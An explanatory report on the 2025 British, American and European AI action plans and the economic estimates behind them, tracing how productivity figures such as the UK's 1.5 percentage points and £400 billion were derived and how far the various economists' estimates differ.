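# The growth, productivity and investment projections behind opportunity-first AI policy in 2025

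## What did the 2025 AI plans promise, and what do the growth terms mean?

Opportunity-first AI policy is government policy whose main stated aim is to gain the economic benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, with safety as a supporting aim. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union all moved sharply towards it during 2025. In November 2023 Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. A few days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. By the end of 2025 all three had published plans focused mainly on computing power, adoption, investment and growth.

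### The plans in date order

Britain published its plan first, on 13 January 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write it soon after Labour won the July 2024 election. Clifford (2025), in *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, made fifty recommendations and told ministers that AI could be their "single biggest lever" for achieving their goals, above all growth. The first of his four working principles was "Be on the side of innovators". He wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. If that was not enough, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" might issue trial licences that override sector rules. He also said the government should keep supporting the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models.

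The UK government replied to Clifford's report in a second paper of the same name and date, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In its foreword, Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed the report and called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". A press release that day, the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), announced that ministers would take forward all fifty recommendations. This was nearly right, but in the reply officials agreed only in part to some of them, such as a copyright-cleared set of British media for training models. They also promised to consult on a law covering the critical risks of the most powerful models.

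Later in January the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published the Competitiveness Compass, a programme for the whole European economy that included AI. The Commission's dedicated AI paper, the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), followed on 9 April. The plan set out to make the EU "a leading AI continent" through computing infrastructure, data, adoption, skills and easier compliance with the AI Act. It adopted the Compass's idea of AI gigafactories, which are computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each.

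The American plan came out on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race". Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a newsletter post by someone who worked on the plan, credits it to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the President's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025) counted more than 90 federal actions in it. The order of topics suggests the plan's priorities. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* summary, "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" is the first item under the first of three pillars. Research into how models work inside and how to control them is tenth on that list, and biosecurity is the last item under the last pillar.

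The European Commission returned to AI adoption on 8 October with its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), which urged companies and public bodies to follow an "AI first policy". This means considering AI when they have a problem to solve, weighing its benefits and risks, and building on European systems. The Commission committed around €1 billion from its funding programmes to the measures.

The opportunity-first label fits the EU least well. The AI Act remained binding law, and the Commission presented trustworthy AI as one of Europe's strengths in the market. Open Future, a group that follows European digital policy, describes the April plan on its tracking page, *AI Continent Action Plan*, as a strategic shift that sets industrial competitiveness "alongside regulation", which seems accurate. Clifford and the White House both treated regulation primarily as a potential obstacle, though Clifford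 also thought good rules could speed adoption.

### Why growth carried the argument

British ministers had faced weak productivity growth for seventeen years. Output per hour worked grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year between 1997 and 2007 but by only 0.9 percent a year between 2007 and 2024, according to the *Annual Report 2026* (2026) of the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, which advises the British government on industrial policy. Had the earlier rate continued, output per hour in 2024 would have been about a fifth higher. The Council reports that, as a consequence for households, average real wages in August 2026 were just £9 a week above their level at the start of 2008.

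The Labour government had set itself the target of the highest sustained growth in the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, but was not on course to meet it. Clifford found it "hard to imagine" Britain getting there without AI. He also described Britain as a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation, which partly explains AI's appeal. The technology might raise output and tax receipts without a large bill up front.

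European policymakers had similar worries and also feared falling behind. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report to the Commission that slower productivity growth explained most of the EU's income gap with the United States. The Commission added that only 13.5 percent of EU companies used AI in 2024. It also conceded that the EU trailed the United States and China in data centre capacity and relied heavily on infrastructure that others control. Its case for AI was therefore about both productivity and dependence, and a reader who doubts the productivity gains could still accept the argument about dependence.

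Washington emphasised rivalry with China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), a summary on the legal site Lawfare, describes a policy that treats dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. The White House summary presents growth mostly as a prize for winning, alongside "human flourishing" and security. If the reason to move fast is that a rival will otherwise get there first, the argument does not need a particular GDP figure, and a low estimate would not defeat it. The British case was more vulnerable to disappointing growth. Starmer also spoke of a global race, but his government had tied AI to a growth target, and people can check whether growth meets it.

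### What the growth terms mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or sometimes output per worker. GDP equals output per hour multiplied by total hours worked, so an economy can grow because people work more or because they produce more per hour. A productivity gain therefore may not raise GDP by the same percentage. If AI raises output per hour by 10 percent but total hours fall by 10 percent because firms need fewer staff, GDP falls by 1 percent (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

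Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Capital here means equipment, buildings and software. Economists usually separate the parts like this:

labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If capital earns a third of national income and capital per hour grows by 3 percent, capital contributes 1 percentage point to labour productivity growth. If labour productivity grows by 2 percent, the remaining 1 point is TFP growth. When firms are investing heavily, TFP will grow more slowly than labour productivity, and a boom in data centres could raise labour productivity for a while with no gain in TFP. Economists publish estimates of AI's effect in both measures, so comparing them without converting can make estimates that agree appear to conflict.

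A percentage point is the unit for a change in a rate. Growth that rises from 1 percent to 2.5 percent a year has risen by 1.5 percentage points, or by 150 percent. An economy of size 100 reaches about 110 after ten years if it grows by 1 percent a year, and about 128 if it grows by 2.5 percent. The difference in the first year is only 1.5, small enough to fall within routine revisions to the statistics, and most of the gain comes late in the decade.

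The same example shows why a sum of money needs a date and a method of counting. In the tenth year the faster economy produces 17.5 more than the slower one. Over the ten years, the extra output averages about 9 a year and adds up to about 92. Someone could honestly quote any of these three figures as "the gain", and the largest is about ten times the smallest.

Economists also distinguish a level effect, a one-time rise in the size of the economy, from a growth effect, a faster rate of growth each year. Suppose AI makes the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and firms take ten years to put it to full use. The economy grows about 2.5 percent a year for the decade, from 100 to 128, and then growth falls back to 1 percent. After twenty years the economy stands at about 141. With a true growth effect, growth stays at 2.5 percent and the economy reaches about 164.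 The first decade's statistics would be the same in both cases. A claim about "a decade" of faster growth is therefore compatible with either effect, and showing that the faster growth would last requires a separate argument.

A forecast states what the forecaster thinks is most likely to happen, while a scenario gives a model's result under chosen assumptions, which need not be likely. Scenarios are usually stated with an "if", which tends to be dropped when a minister quotes a number from a research paper in a speech.

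### The headline figures

The British government's press release of 13 January 2025 opens with a flat prediction that AI "will deliver a decade of national renewal", but its economic estimates are conditional. Citing the International Monetary Fund (IMF), it said AI could raise productivity by "as much as 1.5 percentage points a year" if the country fully embraced it. If fully realised, the gains could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade. Percentage points measure changes in rates, so the IMF estimate makes sense only as a claim about productivity growth. That is a very large claim for Britain, because adding 1.5 points to the average growth of 0.9 percent since 2007 gives 2.4 percent a year, faster than the country managed in the decade before the financial crisis.

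Clifford's figure is larger and comes with less explanation. Clifford wrote that AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030", citing an outside study in a footnote. Clifford gave no range and did not say whether the figure meant extra output in 2030 alone or a total for the years up to it.

The government has since produced its own, much lower estimate. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer on 26 October 2026 that productivity growth could be 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points higher as a result of AI adoption and investment in data. Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain" and equated them to £55–140 billion of extra gross value added, a measure of output close to GDP, in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion. Narayan did not withdraw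 the £400 billion figure.

The American summary has no figure for growth or productivity. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the plan's phrase "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". The European Commission wrote on its *AI Continent Action Plan* fact page that AI "will drive productivity gains", but did not put a number on them. The April plan does include two large sums. The Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion through a scheme called InvestAI, but this is investment, not a measure of growth. Trade inside the EU could also rise by €360 billion if language technology breaks down language barriers.

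| Place | Figure | Who gave it | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Up to 1.5 percentage points a year on productivity growth | UK government, citing the IMF | Press release, January 2025 |
| UK | Up to £47 billion a year, averaged over a decade | UK government | Press release, January 2025 |
| UK | £400 billion by 2030 | Clifford | Independent report for ministers, January 2025 |
| UK, later estimate | 0.4–1.3 percentage points on productivity growth; £55–140 billion in 2030 | Kanishka Narayan, reported by Stan | Written answer to Parliament, October 2026 |
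| US | No growth figure | White House | Web summary of the July 2025 plan |
| EU | "Productivity gains", no number | European Commission | Fact page on the April 2025 plan |
| EU | Up to €360 billion more trade within the EU, from language technology | European Commission | Policy paper, April 2025 |
| EU | €200 billion of investment (an input) | European Commission | Policy paper, April 2025 |

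## How do economists estimate what AI will add to output?

Several of the growth figures that British ministers have quoted trace back to a small group of economists, who mostly rely on two methods. The first is to estimate how much AI lowers the cost of individual work tasks and add up the savings across the economy. The second is to measure how much electricity or computers raised productivity growth and assume that AI will have a similar effect. The sums are simple enough to redo on a pocket calculator, which is worth doing because the central estimates range from under 0.1 to almost 2 percentage points a year, and most of that gap comes from the inputs each economist chose.

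### The task-based formula

A job is a bundle of tasks. An accountant checks invoices, reconciles accounts, writes to clients and meets them, and AI may help a lot with some of these and hardly at all with others. Economists who use the task-based method treat the whole economy as a long list of such tasks, each with its share of GDP, and multiply four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those for which firms adopt it × labour cost saved per task × labour's share of the cost

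A task counts as exposed if AI could do it or speed it up substantially. Adoption is lower than exposure because firms will use AI only where it is profitable. Economists usually estimate the cost saving from experiments in which some workers get an AI tool and others do not. They include labour's share of the cost because a task also uses office space and equipment, and those costs do not fall in proportion to the worker's time.

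The justification for this arithmetic is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity becomes slightly more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that improvement multiplied by the activity's weight in GDP:

percentage rise in TFP ≈ sum over all activities of (activity's share of GDP × percentage fall in its cost)

Suppose preparing documents takes up 2 percent of GDP and new software cuts the cost by a quarter. The country gets the same documents and has resources worth 0.5 percent of GDP left over, so TFP rises by about 0.5 percent. Economists do not need to know where the spare resources go, because in competitive markets an extra hour of work is worth about the same wherever people use it.

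Hulten's result is accurate only for small changes. If AI cut the cost of documents by 90 percent, people might order far more of them or spend far less on them, and the 2 percent weight would be wrong. Economists who apply the theorem also assume that people whose time AI frees find equally valuable work.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), using inputs from existing studies. The exposure figure of about 20 percent (19.9 in the paper) comes from researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* The adoption figure, 23 percent, comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images). The saving of 27 percent is the average from two experiments,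 one with customer service staff and one on professional writing. Labour's share of the cost is 0.57.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070

AI would therefore affect 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks by value (0.199 × 0.23) and cut their cost by about 15 percent (0.27 × 0.57). Together, these figures imply that TFP would rise by 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered his estimate to under 0.55 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn, while many others depend on context and have no clear measure of success. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," he told MIT.

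The 0.7 percent figure is cumulative, but readers can easily mistake it for an annual one. The economist Tyler Cowen warned against this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post on an early draft of the paper, and added that 0.7 points *a year* would have been a plausible estimate.

### Other inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but changed three of its four inputs. They raised exposure to 60 percent, using a study that rates jobs by the abilities they require. They also raised adoption to 50 percent, and raised the saving to 40 percent by including an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu had left out as too narrow.

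0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

The result is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. With the lowest and highest inputs found in the literature, the estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

Aghion and Bunel make a strong case against the 23 percent figure. It comes from the computer vision study, which found that at current costs US firms would save money by automating only 23 percent of the vision tasks that AI could do. Keeping that number for a decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that pace the study implies about 50 percent after ten years. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure seems weaker. A job can require abilities that AI has even if most of its hours go to tasks that AI can't do, and they simply assume that the share of exposed jobs carries over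 to GDP. The exposure figure matters a great deal, because their adoption rate combined with Acemoglu's other inputs gives a gain of only 1.5 percent over a decade.

*AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, describes a similar gap. It compares Acemoglu's lower figure of 0.06 points a year with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which applies the same accounting framework to data on how people use its Claude models. Anthropic's estimate is probably biased upwards, because the company sells Claude and people presumably use it for the tasks where it helps most.

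### How the OECD reached 0.4 to 1.3 points for the UK

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applied the task method industry by industry. In *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The labour productivity range is higher because it also includes the extra investment that firms make when productivity rises.

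Estimating the gain industry by industry lets economists include two effects that a single economy-wide sum would miss. The first raises the total, because cheaper accounting also cuts costs for the carmaker that buys it. The second, named after the economist William Baumol, lowers it. If AI makes finance and software much cheaper but customers don't want much more of either, slow-improving industries such as construction take up a growing share of GDP and reduce average growth. This effect reduces the gain in the OECD scenarios where demand hardly responds to price and workers cannot change industry.

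The British figure comes from a follow-up by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. For each industry, they multiplied the gain per task by exposure and adoption. They set the gain per task at 30 percent, the average of the three most precisely measured experimental results. They counted all of it as TFP, arguing that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the desk and the computer. Acemoglu multiplies the gain by 0.57 at this step, so counting all of it is enough to make the OECD's estimate about three-quarters larger.

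They counted a firm as adopting AI only if it uses AI regularly in its core business, which excludes occasional uses such as an employee drafting an email. They then assumed that adoption would follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Their slow scenario is based on the spread of electricity, the medium one on computers and the internet, and the fast one on mobile phones. Under these scenarios, between 30 and about 60 percent of firms in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany would have adopted AI by 2034.

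Across the G7, AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the slow scenario, 0.5 to 1 point in the medium one and 0.8 to 1.3 points in the fast one. For Britain and the United States the full range is 0.4 to 1.3 points, which Kanishka Narayan also gave Parliament in October 2026. The top of that range is about three times the bottom. Faster adoption seems to account for a doubling, and most of the rest comes from assuming better software built on top of the 2023 language models, which raises the share of tasks exposed to AI in industries such as finance from about 50 to about 80 percent.

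Britain does well in this exercise because the five most exposed industries make up about 23 percent of its economy, against around 15 percent in Japan, Italy and Germany. But the OECD team had no British adoption statistics comparable with those of most other G7 countries, so they predicted Britain's starting adoption rate from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The British range therefore depends on an estimated starting rate as well as an assumed path of adoption.

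### How a similar formula gives 20 percent

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, December 2025) reaches a far larger estimate with what looks like Acemoglu's formula. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked unaided, and the rest used one of thirteen language models of different ages through a chat window. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analysing test results. Merali paid a fixed sum per acceptable task, plus bonuses for quality, so base pay per minute measures speed. It was 81 percent higher with AI. Each additional year of model progress cut the time by about 8 percent.

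Merali then estimated the gain for the whole US economy over ten years:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

Merali uses Acemoglu's figures for exposure and labour's share but drops the adoption term. Merali assumes that AI will be cost-effective on every exposed task because running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. Merali also replaces Acemoglu's 27 percent with 175 percent, calculated by starting from the 81 percent gain and extending the 8 percent yearly improvement to the middle of the decade (1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.75, a rise of 175 percent).

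The formula requires a cost saving, but Merali uses a 175 percent rise in productivity as if the two were interchangeable. The difference is small for a 27 percent rise in productivity, which cuts the time needed by 21 percent, but it grows with larger rises because a cost saving cannot exceed 100 percent. A 175 percent rise makes a worker 2.75 times as fast, so a task takes 36 percent of the original time, a saving of 64 percent. Using 64 instead of 175 gives a gain of 7.2 percent over the decade. Restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent for adoption as well lowers the gain to 1.7 percent.

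| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Adoption | Figure used per task | Labour's share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Merali | 19.9% | left out | 175% (productivity rise) | 0.57 | 19.9% |
| Merali, with the rise converted to a saving | 19.9% | left out | 64% | 0.57 | 7.2% |

Merali's estimate is about 28 times Acemoglu's. Dropping the adoption term accounts for a factor of 4.3, and using a productivity rise instead of a saving accounts for another factor of 2.75. Only the remaining factor of about 2.4 reflects more capable AI.

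The higher figure has some merit, because all 175 percent would count as extra output if clients wanted 2.75 times as much analysis and report-writing at today's prices. But more supply normally pushes prices down. If people kept spending the same share of their income on these tasks, the gain would be about 12 percent. Merali's experiment therefore supports a gain of about 7 to 12 percent over the decade, assuming AI is adopted on every exposed task. That is roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year, and the OECD's adoption rates would cut it by around half.

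Merali thinks 19.9 percent "may still represent a lower bound", partly because the calculation ignores AI's effect on research. It also leaves out improvements in the quality of the work. Participants had only a text chat with few tools, so the results may understate what the models can do. But Merali applies results from three professions to every exposed task in the economy.

### Reasoning from electricity and computers

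Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate by comparing AI with earlier technologies instead of analysing tasks. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points as factories took up electricity, from 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 points as firms took up computers and the internet, from 1.4 percent a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to productivity growth.

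Some economists use the history of electricity to explain why the gain from AI should arrive about now. Early electric factories kept the layout of the water mill, with one central shaft driving every machine. Productivity gains came in the 1910s, about thirty years after the technology was invented, once each machine had its own small motor and managers could arrange the floor to suit the work. Modern machine learning dates from the 1990s, so a similar delay would put its gains in the 2020s.

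This kind of estimate includes effects that a list of existing tasks leaves out, such as new products and reorganised firms. But it rests on only two cases, and the result depends on which one is used. The comparison also attributes the whole acceleration to one technology, although much else changed in Europe between 1899 and 1932. The 0.8 figure is open to argument too. Economists who measure the full contribution of computers directly, rather than just the speed-up in growth, get 1 to 1.5 points a year for the American boom of the 1990s, according to Filippucci and colleagues.

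Both booms ended, and growth fell back to 1.4 percent a year in Europe after 1932 and to 1.0 percent in the United States after 2007. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from AI to fade in the same way once firms have finished adopting it, so their estimate is a one-time gain spread over a decade rather than a permanent rise in the growth rate.

### How Goldman Sachs reached 1.5 points

The investment bank Goldman Sachs published its estimate in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues. Two of the bank's economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, did the analysis, using task data to estimate which workers AI would affect and older studies of firms to estimate by how much. The IMF's figure for Britain derives from their analysis.

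Goldman Sachs economists began with an official American database that describes the tasks in over 900 occupations. They judged that AI could handle 13 of its 39 types of work activity, up to difficulty 4 on a scale of 7, and ruled out jobs that are mostly physical or outdoors. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of current work. They assumed it would replace workers if it could do at least half of their job (7 percent of employment), help them if it could do 10 to 49 percent (63 percent of employment), and make no difference if it could do less (30 percent of employment).

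The growth estimate combines three effects. Firms save the wages of the workers they replace. The workers who stay become more productive. Most of the replaced workers find new jobs that are only slightly less productive than the old ones. Hatzius and colleagues base the size of the second effect on five studies of firms that adopted AI, where output per worker typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster afterwards. Spread over ten years, the three effects add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, which would double its recent pace. The economists note that electric motors and personal computers each brought a boost of about the same size.

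Most of the estimated 1.5-point boost depends on the firm studies. The estimate is still 1.2 points if AI replaces no workers. All five studies date from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT, and cover older kinds of AI. Firms that adopt new technology early may already have been improving faster than others. Hatzius and colleagues concede that the results are hard to apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

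The estimate also has no fixed start date, because its ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. If the gains took twenty years instead, the annual boost would halve. The boost would be 0.3 percentage points a year if AI were much weaker than assumed, and 2.9 points if it were much stronger. The economists left the gains out of the bank's baseline forecast because they thought the timing and size too uncertain.

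In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Briggs and Kodnani forecast that AI would add only 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034. They still thought widespread adoption could add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, but that figure is a scenario, not a forecast. The forecast is lower partly because the bank already assumed steady technological progress, much of it from computing, so adding the whole AI boost on top would count some gains twice. Underlying productivity growth also tends to slow as countries get richer, and AI would partly offset that.

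### What these methods leave out

The task formula measures the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply. If AI helped doctors cure a disease that nobody can treat today, no existing task would become cheaper, so the formula would show no gain. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but sets aside the most important channels.

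Faster research is probably the biggest of these. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate of 0.68 points may be a lower bound because a steady flow of extra ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, has tried to count AI as an improvement in how firms innovate. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year of extra labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to the abstract for a talk on MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker* page.

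Jones and Tonetti have a different objection to treating AI's gains as one-off cost savings. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the American industries Jones and Tonetti studied. An estimate that fixes the saving per task at 27 percent for a decade leaves out this later gain.

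Growth could exceed the task-based estimates by the most if AI does part of AI research, because each better system would help build the next one faster. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) review models of this kind in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. In one, by Davidson and colleagues, growth can accelerate without limit even if some research steps are hard to automate, provided that automation spreads fast enough. In several others, including one by Jones and Tonetti, the slowest steps hold back the whole process. A laboratory that generates ideas a thousand times faster still has to wait for its clinical trials. The disagreement is over how quickly AI can take over those slow steps. Even if the sceptics are right, the slow steps only limit how far growth can exceed the task-based estimates, and are no reason to think those estimates are too high.

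The estimates may be too high because the formula leaves out the money and time it takes to reorganise a firm before the change brings any gains. It also leaves out workers who lose their jobs and stay out of work. Hatzius and colleagues assume that most displaced workers find nearly equivalent jobs, but they also report research showing that since the 1980s automation has removed work faster than it has created it. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large technology companies already control the data and computing power and could keep new rivals out, as they think happened after the internet boom.

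Productivity statistics leave out some of AI's harms. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. With weak climate policy, the damage from extra emissions cancelled about a fifth of AI's economic gains if AI resembled earlier computing, and about a quarter if it resembled the Industrial Revolution. With a well-chosen carbon tax, the loss fell below 4 percent in both cases. Acemoglu argues that some new tasks, such as designing systems to manipulate people online, can add to GDP while leaving people worse off.

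None of these estimates has a term for accidents or deliberate misuse. The task formula cannot produce a loss, because none of its inputs can be negative. Two economists could enter the same four numbers and get the same gain even if one expected a serious AI disaster within the decade and the other thought it impossible.

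## Where did the UK's 1.5 percentage points and £47 billion come from?

The 1.5 percentage point figure in the British press release of January 2025 was originally an assumption in a model that IMF economists built to study how AI might change inequality in Britain. For one scenario, they had to assume how much AI would raise productivity, and they based the figure on studies of firms that Goldman Sachs had summarised. A year later, ministers were presenting it as an IMF estimate of what AI could do for the country. The £47 billion appears to be the government's own conversion of that rate into pounds, and the two figures are consistent only on an unusual reading of the £47 billion.

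### A model built to study inequality

Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues described the model in *Gen-AI*, a staff discussion note published in January 2024. Notes in this series give the views of IMF economists, not those of the institution. The team chose Britain because AI could affect a large share of its jobs, and because British surveys record household assets, which the model needs to track income from wealth as well as wages. Someone whose pay falls because of AI may still gain overall by owning shares in the firms that use it, though most low-income households own very little.

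In this model, AI affects the economy through three channels. It takes over some tasks, which moves income from workers to the owners of capital. It raises demand for workers in jobs that are complementary to AI, such as medicine and judging, where AI helps but a human still has to decide. It may also make the whole economy more productive, which leads firms to invest and hire more.

Cazzaniga and colleagues set the amount of work AI would take over using labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than owners. In Britain that share fell by 5.5 percentage points between 1980 and 2014, and they assumed AI would cause a fall of the same size. They also assumed that AI is "adopted at its maximum potential", so no firm in the model delays using AI or lacks the staff to use it.

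Both assumptions probably overstate the effect. Cazzaniga and colleagues attribute the earlier 5.5-point fall mainly to the automation of routine work, but they also mention trade, higher profit margins and weaker trade unions. That fall also took 34 years, while most of the gains in the model arrive within ten. The IMF's later study of Britain, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), makes the gains depend on conditions such as regulation, skills and financing.

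All three scenarios include full adoption and the same fall in labour's share, but they differ in how much AI helps the workers it does not replace.

| Scenario | What AI does for workers it complements | Rise in output | Rise in TFP | Output gain per year if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complementarity | Raises demand for them mildly | Almost 10% | Small | About 0.9% |
| High complementarity | Raises demand for them strongly | Almost 10% | Small | About 0.9% |
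| High complementarity and high productivity | Raises demand for them strongly and makes them more productive | 16% | Almost 4% | 1.5% |

These estimates are level effects. The economists compared Britain's economy before AI with its economy after it has fully adjusted to AI, which in the best case is 16 percent larger. Most of that gain comes in the first ten years, and the comparison does not imply faster growth afterwards.

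### How 1.5 got into the third scenario

Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed the productivity gain from AI in the third scenario rather than deriving it from the model. They set the size of the boost so that workers' productivity would grow close to 1.5 percentage points a year faster during the first ten years. They justified this value in one sentence, which places it at the "lower end of firm-level studies" and cites Briggs and Kodnani, the Goldman Sachs economists, for those studies.

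Economists call this calibration, and it is ordinary practice. Cazzaniga and colleagues wanted to know who would gain and who would lose if AI raised productivity, so they had to assume a plausible increase. Their figure was fairly cautious, since the firm studies that Goldman Sachs used typically found gains of 2 to 3 points a year. They warned readers that their results depended on "potentially strong calibration assumptions" and compared the uncertainty to that around the arrival of electricity. But because the productivity figure was an assumption, the model's results are not evidence for it.

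The UK figure of 1.5 percentage points also happens to match Goldman Sachs's estimate for the United States. Citing Goldman Sachs on America and the IMF on Britain as two separate findings counts much of the same evidence twice.

The economists assumed only part of the 1.5 points directly. In the first two scenarios, output rises by almost 10 percent with no productivity target, purely because machines take over work and firms invest more. So roughly 0.9 of the 1.5 points comes from the assumed fall in labour's share, and about 0.6 comes from the boost taken from the firm studies.

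Most of the gain in the best scenario comes from investment. TFP rises by almost 4 percent, or about 0.4 points a year, which is less than the 0.68 points Aghion and Bunel estimated and far more than Acemoglu's 0.07. The rest of the 16 percent gain has to come from more equipment, buildings and software. If hours worked stay the same and capital earns between a third and two-fifths of national income, Britain would need a capital stock 30 to 40 percent larger than it would otherwise have had. (This is a rough calculation, not the IMF's.) Extra demand for capital also raises interest rates by almost 0.4 percentage points in all three scenarios, which would make borrowing more expensive for a Treasury short of money.

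The gains are also very unequal. In its press release, the government introduced the IMF's figure by saying that backing AI "to the hilt" could put more money in working people's pockets. That happens in the third scenario, where total income rises by 2 percent for low-income workers and almost 14 percent for high-income workers. In the second scenario, low-income workers lose 2 percent and those at the top gain almost 8 percent, even though the national economy still grows by almost a tenth. Whether poorer workers gain at all therefore depends on the productivity boost, which the economists assumed.

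*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), the full paper on the model, came out on 4 April 2025, nearly three months after the press release. It lets firms choose whether to adopt AI, and warns that a model without that choice can understate how much AI widens the wealth gap.

### From a scenario to an expectation

In April 2024 the same model of the British economy appeared in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The chapter on slowing world growth, by Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024), included a short box on AI by Marina Tavares, who had worked on the staff note. She dropped the low-complementarity scenario, kept the other two and wrote that Britain's productivity gains "are expected to range from 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year".

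The box gives no formula for this range, but it is almost certainly the gains in the two scenarios spread over a decade. Growth of 1.5 percent a year for ten years makes an economy 16 percent larger (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16), which is the gain in the best scenario. Growth of 0.9 percent a year makes it 9.4 percent larger, which fits the "almost 10 percent" in the other scenario. Both scenarios assume that firms use AI to its full potential, so even 0.9 is far from a pessimistic estimate, and slow adoption would give a lower figure.

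The box puts the worldwide gain at 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year, and the gains in many poorer countries at less than half of Britain's. Tavares attributes Britain's larger gain to its digital infrastructure, skilled workforce, innovation and regulation. Britain also has more jobs that AI affects heavily and mostly helps. About 27 percent of workers in advanced economies hold such jobs, compared with 16 percent in emerging markets and 8 percent in low-income countries. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* puts Britain's share at 35 percent. It is therefore reasonable to think that AI would benefit Britain more than most countries, whether or not the 1.5-point estimate is right.

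Li and colleagues were more careful in the main text of the chapter. Their baseline put world growth at 2.8 percent in 2030 and assumed that technology would improve at its historical pace. Wide adoption of AI was one of several other scenarios, along with higher migration, rising public debt and world trade splitting into rival blocs. They called AI's effect on growth "highly uncertain" and asked readers to treat all the scenario figures as indicative. In their worst case, the split in trade would cut world growth by 0.8 points, enough to cancel the gain in their best case for AI.

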